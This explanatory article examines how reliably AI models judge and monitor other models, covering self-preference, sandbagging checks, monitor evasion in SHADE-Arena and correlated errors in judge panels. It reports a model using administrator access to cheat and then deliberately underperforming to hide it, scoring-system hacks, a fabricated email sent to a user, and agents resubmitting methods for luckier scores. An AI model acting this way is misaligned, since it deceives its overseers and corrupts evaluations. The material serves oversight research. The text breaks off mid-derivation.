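Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way. It does not consider the risk significant, because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

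The second reason is circular to the extent that the evidence came from software the model had worked on. The first isn't circular, but it is a belief about Anthropic's models in general and doesn't show that this software works. Running the repaired software on transcripts with known faults would be a better check. This matters even if the model has no bad intentions, because an honest mistake in the scoring code can also hide a failure. Anthropic warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

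Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April, describes an audit in which the model also judged itself. Anthropic had previously always used an earlier model as the auditor, to reduce the risk of models grading their own outputs favorably. But Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at drawing out concerning behavior in realistic situations, so Anthropic ran the audit twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 as auditor and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. There was no metric on which Mythos Preview scored significantly worse than an earlier model in one run and significantly better in the other. Anthropic saw no indication that the model favored itself.

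This is good evidence against a large bias, but the comparison can't isolate the judge's effect because the auditor changed too. If Mythos Preview elicits more misbehavior as an auditor and scores it more leniently as a judge, the two effects offset each other. Having each judge also score the transcripts from the other run would separate them, but it wouldn't reveal misbehavior that both Claude models miss.

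### Testing whether Claude favors Claude

Anthropic has tested its judges for self-preference by changing only which model was named as a transcript's author. Claude models read transcripts of an AI agent at work and scored the safety of its behavior from 0 to 10. Some transcripts included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user or expanding the agent's own permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript to either Claude or another frontier model, but a model outside the test had produced them all.

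In tests for the Opus 4.6 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores to transcripts with Claude's name on them, especially when the instructions identified the graders as Claude. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In later tests, Anthropic found noticeable favoritism from Sonnet 4.6 in three of four variants. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

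These results support using the Opus models rather than the smaller ones as judges, but they measure only the effect of a model's name on the judge. A judge may also recognize another Claude model's style when no name is given, or share its standards for acceptable behavior.

When a user asked Opus 4.6 to forward an email that didn't exist, the model sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. If a judge sees this as useful initiative and gives it 9 out of 10 whichever model is named on the transcript, the measured favoritism is zero, but the judge misses the problem every time. Anthropic caught this behavior in a test where the task was designed to be impossible, so the testers already knew that appearing to complete it was a fault.

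### Reading only the flagged transcripts

Developers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. To look for it in Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts of such tests from the final model and other versions of it. Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and for anything else concerning. If the sandbagging score was above zero or the general concern score was at least 3 out of 10, a researcher reviewed "the grader's responses". The researchers found no explicit sandbagging.

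Anthropic repeated the check for Mythos Preview with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader and slightly higher thresholds. This time the 1,000 transcripts were all 403 from the final model's non-biological tests and 597 from biological tests of a version without harmlessness training. The grader flagged 20 transcripts or excerpts, though Anthropic's breakdown adds up to 21. In several, the model had found a way to cheat but declined to use it, which lowered its score for a good reason. In two, it had hacked the scoring system.

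The researchers classified one case as possible sandbagging. The model had used administrator access to find the correct answers to a machine-learning task, then submitted deliberately imperfect predictions because perfect ones would look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, since the model's stated aim was to hide its cheating rather than its ability.

The result leaves half of the usual table for a detection test empty:

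| | Sandbagging | No sandbagging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Not flagged | Unknown | Unknown | About 980 |

Reviewing the flagged cases shows how many are false alarms, here 19 out of 20, but not how many real cases the grader missed. Anthropic would have found one real case whether the grader had caught the only one or one of fifty. The flagged cases all came from AI research tasks, so nobody reviewed any of the 597 biology transcripts as part of this check.

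The number of misses determines how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose the model sandbags in a fraction $p$ of transcripts, and the grader catches a fraction $r$ of those cases. If the transcripts are independent, the chance that the grader catches nothing in 1,000 of them is

$$(1 - rp)^{1000}.$$

This falls below 5% when $rp$ exceeds about 0.003. A clean result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any sandbagging rate above $0.003/r$.

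| Share of real cases the grader catches | Highest sandbagging rate that a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% |

The check doesn't measure $r$, which is probably lowest for a model that underperforms without writing about its intention. Anthropic says that such sandbagging, if subtle enough, "could easily go undetected". The graders, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, both showed favoritism in the name test, so their grades may also be biased if they knew or guessed that they were grading Claude.

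Researchers could find misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. They could also instruct a model to underperform and count how often the grader flags it. Anthropic already runs this kind of test for sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, a test of covert behavior, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The testers know the side task is there, so they can count how often the monitor misses it. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts when the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read its reasoning, and in 46% when the model could plan where the monitor couldn't see. These figures don't measure the sandbagging grader's miss rate, because both the grader and the behavior differ, but the same method would work for sandbagging.

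A drop in test scores during training can also reveal sandbagging that doesn't show up in any transcript. Anthropic compared successive versions of Opus 4.6 and found a marked drop on eight of about 200 tasks. It attributed six of the drops to causes such as refusals or scores already near the maximum. The other two tasks tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had no clear explanation for those drops but judged them benign after a brief investigation. This comparison doesn't depend on a judge noticing suspicious reasoning, but it would miss a model that had underperformed all along.

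### Human review and outside evidence

Anthropic also uses other developers' models as graders. To compare Opus 4.6 with other companies' models, it ran 362 Petri investigations per model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as auditors. Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript, and Anthropic reported the average. Opus 4.6 consistently scored best or close to best among the models compared.

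Averaging the three scores reduces the effect of any one scorer's favoritism. If the Claude scorer is 0.6 points too lenient toward Claude, the average moves by only 0.2. But the average also hides disagreements between the scorers, which would help identify the transcripts that people most need to read.

People can check a model's grades by reading the answers it graded. In a test of whether Claude defers more to governments when it answers political questions in the local language, Opus 4.5 rated the answers. Researchers then made their own comparison of the answers and found that the ratings generally captured the overall trend. This is the right kind of check, but agreement on a trend is weaker evidence of accurate grading than a measured error rate on individual answers.

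Anthropic also ran its audit on models that it had trained to sabotage the company. Average scores alone didn't distinguish some of these models from others that were merely unreliable, so the audit needed a human reviewer's help to identify them. The experiment tested the audit against known faults, but the models were overt saboteurs, and a model that hides its aims would be harder to catch. Anthropic's AuditBench, a benchmark for auditing methods, has 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors, so researchers can count how many an auditor finds.

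Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic suppressed patterns in Opus 4.6's activations that represent the difference between a test and a real conversation. Suppressing one of these patterns moderately increased misaligned behavior in the audit, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. The ordinary audit scores may therefore be somewhat too favorable, although Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse.

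Some of this evidence still depends on Claude models. A Claude model scored the audits in the suppression experiment. Anthropic also used an early version of Opus 4.6 to build an "activation oracle", a model that describes another model's activations in words. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 grade the oracle's descriptions to estimate how often the evaluated model suspected a test without writing that it did.

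The same suppression method gives cleaner evidence on LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice biology test, because an answer key determines the score rather than a judge's opinion. If Opus 4.6 had been holding back because it recognized a test, suppressing that recognition should have raised its score. Anthropic tried two of the benchmark's tasks and found no significant change on either. This result covers only one benchmark and only the patterns that Anthropic knew to suppress.

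Outside testers don't share the developer's interests, but the model may still recognize their tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early version of Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage of safety research. Shown one test conversation and one real one, the model picked out the test 80% of the time. The institute cautions that the model may behave differently when it has a real opportunity for sabotage. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment because the model mentioned being in an evaluation so often that further testing would have required new experiments.

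Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on the automated audit. But in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit's measure of misaligned behavior but better than Mythos 5, so a model can improve on its predecessor's audit score while its developer becomes less sure that it is safe.

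### Automated researchers that improve the scores

When developers use an audit's scores to decide how to train a model, errors in those scores can affect the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and used the resulting score to plan its next attempt. The agents could not copy behavior from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on three capability benchmarks.

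For each kind of misbehavior, the agents worked to improve the results on three to five public benchmarks. The score on one benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if a method leaves any benchmark unimproved. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

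Each of the ten kinds of misbehavior had one more benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods and tested their choice with Petri. The chosen method did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, with conversations of one, three and five turns. The gains on the hidden benchmarks also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

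This is fairly strong evidence that the methods changed behavior, because Petri was not used to choose them. About three-quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs as training data, but methods survived based on their scores on benchmarks from outside the model. Chen and colleagues argue that an objective benchmark makes such research comparatively safe to automate. Their argument applies best to the benchmarks with a fixed scoring rule, because a language model graded the answers on some of the others.

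The experiment on a production model used a different design. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and Petri scored each one. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

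Here the researchers used Petri scores both to select the winning method and to measure its success. The highest of 50 noisy scores tends to be too high, and repeated attempts can also find methods that exploit the scorer's quirks. To guard against the most obvious shortcuts, the researchers rejected solutions that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or become more aware of being tested. Neither rule would catch a model that had learned to misbehave in ways the scorer misses. In two further experiments, with open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents also optimized Petri scores directly.

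The research agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had reasons to cheat. Opus 4.8 also monitored them, reading the records of 1,601 attempts and confirming cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers didn't report any of the methods from these 39 attempts. Since the same model did the research and monitored it, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehavior still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

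Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks and audits "only proxies" for misalignment in real use. They didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning, and their capability checks covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

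In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Much of that research is hard for people to supervise, so mistakes can go unnoticed. The experiments on small open models avoid part of this problem by using several benchmarks and a separate test. Neither safeguard is available for research on failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

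## Why agreement between different models does not settle the matter

Recent measurements suggest that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a judge shares a model's mistakes, adding a second judge from another company and trusting whatever both accept may therefore not solve the problem. Anthropic did something similar when it averaged scores from three companies' models.

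### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

A false agreement occurs when two checkers both accept a claim that is false. Its rate depends on how often each checker errs and how much their errors overlap. Let $E_1$ be 1 if the first checker accepts a given false claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the shares of false claims that they accept, and $\rho$ for the correlation between $E_1$ and $E_2$. The covariance of the two errors is $\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2] - p_1p_2$, and it also equals $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. Since $\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2]$ is the probability that both checkers err, the false-agreement rate is

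$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the share of false claims that both checkers would accept if their errors were independent, and the second is the share that correlation adds. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.3, the second term is $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$, so both accept 3.7%.

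| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Share of one checker's errors that the other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A fairly weak correlation therefore almost quadruples the number of unnoticed errors. But improving accuracy can reduce them more than lowering the correlation does. Halving the correlation from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers false agreement from 3.7% to about 2.4%, while halving both error rates from 10% to 5% lowers it to about 1.7%.

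### Open models tested in pairs

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured false agreement between pairs of 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets, which included simple factual statements, common misconceptions and questions about short passages. The researchers took each model's verdict both from its text output (the probability of "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true) and from a linear probe trained on labeled claims to detect truth in the model's activations. Two models can give the same output for different internal reasons, so there was some hope that probes would make more independent errors.

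With the usual cutoff of 50%, the outputs of two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims, partly because many of the models are biased toward "Yes". For a fairer comparison, Gorbett and colleagues moved each model's cutoff until its output accepted as many claims as its probe did. They then used the formula to split the remaining false agreement into its two terms:

| | Text outputs | Probes |
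|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 compared with 0.25). The probes were also trained on labels and the outputs were not, so the experiment doesn't show that activations are inherently better evidence than text.

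Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35. False agreement was 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs, but the difference came from two families that had only one model each. These models were less accurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

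False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models. But measuring false agreement exactly requires labels.

### Opposite claims and the consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A checker that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs in which this happens is called the consistency floor, and the false-agreement rate can't be lower than this.

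In their example, two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10, so the false-agreement rate is 10%. In six of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A flip is consistent, so nobody can distinguish it from a correct answer without knowing which claim is true.

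The verdicts also don't give a useful upper limit on the false-agreement rate. Suppose that in 84 of the remaining 90 pairs, the true claim is the only one that both checkers accept. Both checkers then accept some claim in common in 94 pairs. Except in the six contradictory pairs, we can't tell from the verdicts whether that claim is true or false, so the false-agreement rate could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that this range is the narrowest possible without assumptions about which claims are true.

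The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on the checker. For text outputs with the usual cutoff, it detected 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, because models biased toward "Yes" often accept both claims. After correction for this bias, it detected 30% to 78%. It detected the least, only 5%, with probes on the passage questions, where shared flips made up 73% of the false agreement. Those probes were trained on both claims of each pair, which pushes them toward consistent answers whether or not the answers are right. A floor near zero therefore doesn't show that two checkers rarely share errors.

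The floor works because it adds a fact from outside the models, that exactly one claim in each pair is true. If a badly written pair contains two true claims, the floor is wrong, because it counts two checkers that correctly accept both as sharing an error.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Better models might be expected to need less checking, but their remaining mistakes may also be harder for another model to catch. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree, the similarity is

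$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent, since they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

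Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two benchmarks, similarity rose with accuracy. The questions' difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. On the leaderboards they used to study judges, Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company. On one leaderboard, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

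Models from different companies may also not be independent of each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Higher accuracy and higher correlation have opposite effects on false agreement. Suppose the two checkers from the first example improve, so that each accepts 5% of false claims instead of 10%, but the correlation between their errors doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. False agreement falls slightly, from 3.7% to 3.1%. But each checker now rejects only 38% of the false claims that the other accepts, down from 63%, so their disagreements reveal a smaller share of their errors.

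These studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a small test of newer models, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 14 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance. A few answer keys may also be wrong, in which case two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error.

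In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the gap is only approximate. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

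### How much nine judges are worth

The case for larger panels goes back to Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority choice of 100 people.

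Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ judges into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent judges.

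The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their votes were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time rather than the expected 0.02%. Having the judges reason in writing before voting raised the correlation to 0.456. The three most correlated pairs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all came from different companies.

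Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, nine models that choose the second aren't clearly wrong. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, it was worth 1.99.

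Studies of other panels report similar numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models are worth 3.5 effective votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, estimates 2.6 for 21 combinations of model and prompt. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives 32 judges about two votes when it counts right and wrong answers, but up to 6.5 when it measures how varied their errors are. The number depends on the task and the measure. Mixing model families helped more in some of these studies than in Kohli's. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

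Panels with the same average correlation between judges' errors can also differ in how often every judge is wrong at once. For example, two panels of three judges might each answer four equally common kinds of question. In the first panel, all three judges are wrong on one kind, and a different single judge is wrong on each of the other three. In the second, no judge is wrong on one kind, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three. In both panels, each judge is wrong on half the questions and any two judges are both wrong on a quarter, so their errors are uncorrelated. But all three judges are wrong together on 25% of questions in the first panel and on none in the second.

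Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured these joint failures directly. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so neither a vote among their answers nor a system for choosing the best model for each problem could have been right on more than 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all the models would fail together on only about 2.3% of problems. With 17 cases the true rate is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), but even the lower end is above the prediction.

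### Why a common error cannot be recovered from the scores

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating judges' error rates from their votes alone and correcting for them. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against that guess. It then uses these rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

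When judges share errors, a method that estimates their accuracy from their agreement overrates the wrong judges. Suppose that judges A and B are wrong on the same 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and judge C is wrong on 10 others. A and B always agree with each other, and C disagrees with them on 30 questions. The method will estimate that A and B are always right and that C is wrong 30% of the time, although C is the most accurate of the three. These estimates fit the votes perfectly, so the votes alone can't show that they are wrong.

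The same thing happens in practice. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on false agreement, but on film reviews the true rate exceeded this limit for 51 of 78 pairs of text outputs. In Kohli's main test, the method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Even weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the majority's score only to 72.2%. The method did slightly better than the majority on one of three other tests.

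Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the problem is more general. Write a judge's score for an answer as its true quality plus an error, $r_j = q + e_j$. For any quantity $h$ that varies from answer to answer, the same scores could have come from different qualities and errors:

$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

If three judge models score an answer 7, 8 and 9, its quality may be 8, with errors that average to zero. Its quality may also be 6, with the same errors plus two points that every judge adds because the answer is long. The scores are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

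Afrin and Shihab also show why low disagreement is ambiguous. Suppose that $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ with average correlation $\rho$, and that no judge is stricter than the others overall. The variance of the panel's average error and the expected disagreement among the judges are then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

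For five judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$, these formulas give the following values:

| Correlation | Variance of the panel's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the correlation between the judges' errors rises, the judges agree more but their average becomes less reliable. Low disagreement could also mean that the judges make only small errors, and telling the two explanations apart requires knowing $\sigma^2$. The shared error is most harmful when a developer uses the panel to pick the best of many answers, because the chosen answer will tend to be one that all the judges overrate.

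### Correcting for a known bias

A developer may already suspect what the shared error is. Many judges prefer long or elaborate answers, so it seems natural to estimate this preference from their choices and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the choices don't contain the necessary information. In the usual model, a judge's preference for answer $a$ over answer $b$ depends on

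$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + c\,(x_a - x_b),$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it isn't, and $c$ is the strength of the bias. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from $c$ leaves all the preferences unchanged. An elaborate answer may win because it is better or because the judge likes elaboration, and both explanations fit equally well. In 48 sets of real verdicts, changing the assumed bias made no difference to how well the model could fit the data. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help either.

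Software for this correction still returns an estimate because it starts from the assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration. The correction works well when that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues tested it on answers they had padded with empty elaboration regardless of quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of the five best answers it found from 50% to 82%. But longer answers are often better. On a set of news summaries where people gave longer ones higher scores, the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, it lowered the share from 58% to 52%.

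Xu and colleagues offer two ways to find out whether a correction is justified. The first is to apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In their tests with ten or more labels, this rule never let through a harmful correction, though it also missed many helpful ones. The second is to write a plain and an elaborate version of each answer with the same content, so that any consistent preference between them must be bias. Like the consistency floor, this second test relies on something the developer knows about the texts that isn't in the judge's verdicts.

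### What panels do well

Panels are still useful because they average out errors that only one judge makes. When Afrin and Shihab used judges to select answers to mathematics problems, a panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overrated its chosen answers by less than single judges did. In *SynthAVE*, the panel of 21 did better than any of its members, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

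Kohli's panel was 72.0% accurate in the main test, barely above its best member's 71.8%, and that judge beat the panel in the other three tests. But a developer needs labels to know which judge is best. The judges' individual accuracies in the main test ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so using the panel was clearly better than choosing a judge blindly.

A developer with some labels can also use them to choose a better panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, replacing at most two members of a panel of the most accurate judges made its errors 25% to 56% more varied, and its accuracy rose slightly.

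People can also use disagreement to choose which items to review. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the 681 where it wasn't. If people reviewed every split vote and corrected the mistakes, they would fix about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. But they would have to read about two-thirds of the items, and about 29 errors would remain among the unanimous ones.

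The judges' confidence can help find some of the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues ranked claims that two probes both accepted by how confident the less certain probe was. Among the least confident tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both accepted. This ranking needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and it did better than a dedicated error detector trained on other datasets. But it puts errors that both probes make confidently at the bottom of the list, where people are least likely to check.

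## How many outside labels are needed

A developer who suspects that a judge is biased can measure the bias by having people label some of the same outputs. A few hundred human labels are often enough to correct thousands of the judge's verdicts. But the developer usually still needs more than half as many human labels as they would without a judge.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

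Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 outputs, and the developer wants to know what share would pass a careful human review. They pick 200 outputs at random for people to audit:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 132 | 4 | 136 |
| Humans fail | 28 | 36 | 64 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge passed 24 more of the 200 outputs than the humans did, so it overestimates the pass rate by about 12 percentage points. Subtracting 12 from 80 gives a corrected pass rate of 68%.

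Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study how much it can help with model judges. Write $s$ for the human label (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's verdict. With $n$ audited outputs and $N$ others that only the judge has scored, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right).$$

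The first part is the judge's pass rate on the unaudited outputs. The second is the average gap between the humans and the judge on the audited ones. Because the developer chose the audited outputs at random, the judge's expected pass rate is the same in both parts and cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}] = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{s}] + \mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{s}] = \mathbb{E}[s].$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated audits, however bad the judge is.

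The 200 human labels alone also give 68%, but they are less precise. The variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde{s})}{n} = \frac{0.16}{9800} + \frac{0.1456}{200} \approx 0.00074,$$

which is a standard error of 2.7 points. The human labels alone have a standard error of 3.3 points, and it would take about 292 of them to match the corrected estimate. The judge helps because it partly reveals whether the random sample was a lucky one. If the 200 outputs happen to be better than the rest, the judge will usually pass more than 80% of them, and the formula subtracts some of that luck.

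Nearly all the remaining error comes from the audit, so even an unlimited number of verdicts would leave the standard error at 2.7 points. A bad judge can also make the estimate worse than the human labels alone, because its random mistakes add noise to the second part. A refined version avoids this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde{s}_j\right).$$

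With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the original formula. The best weight here is about 0.71, which lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. In practice the developer has to estimate the weight from the audit, which is unreliable with very few labels. Arawjo's software for such corrections, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels.

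### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It relies on the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad outputs that it fails. In the audit these are 132/136, or 97%, and 36/64, or 56%. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate is $p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

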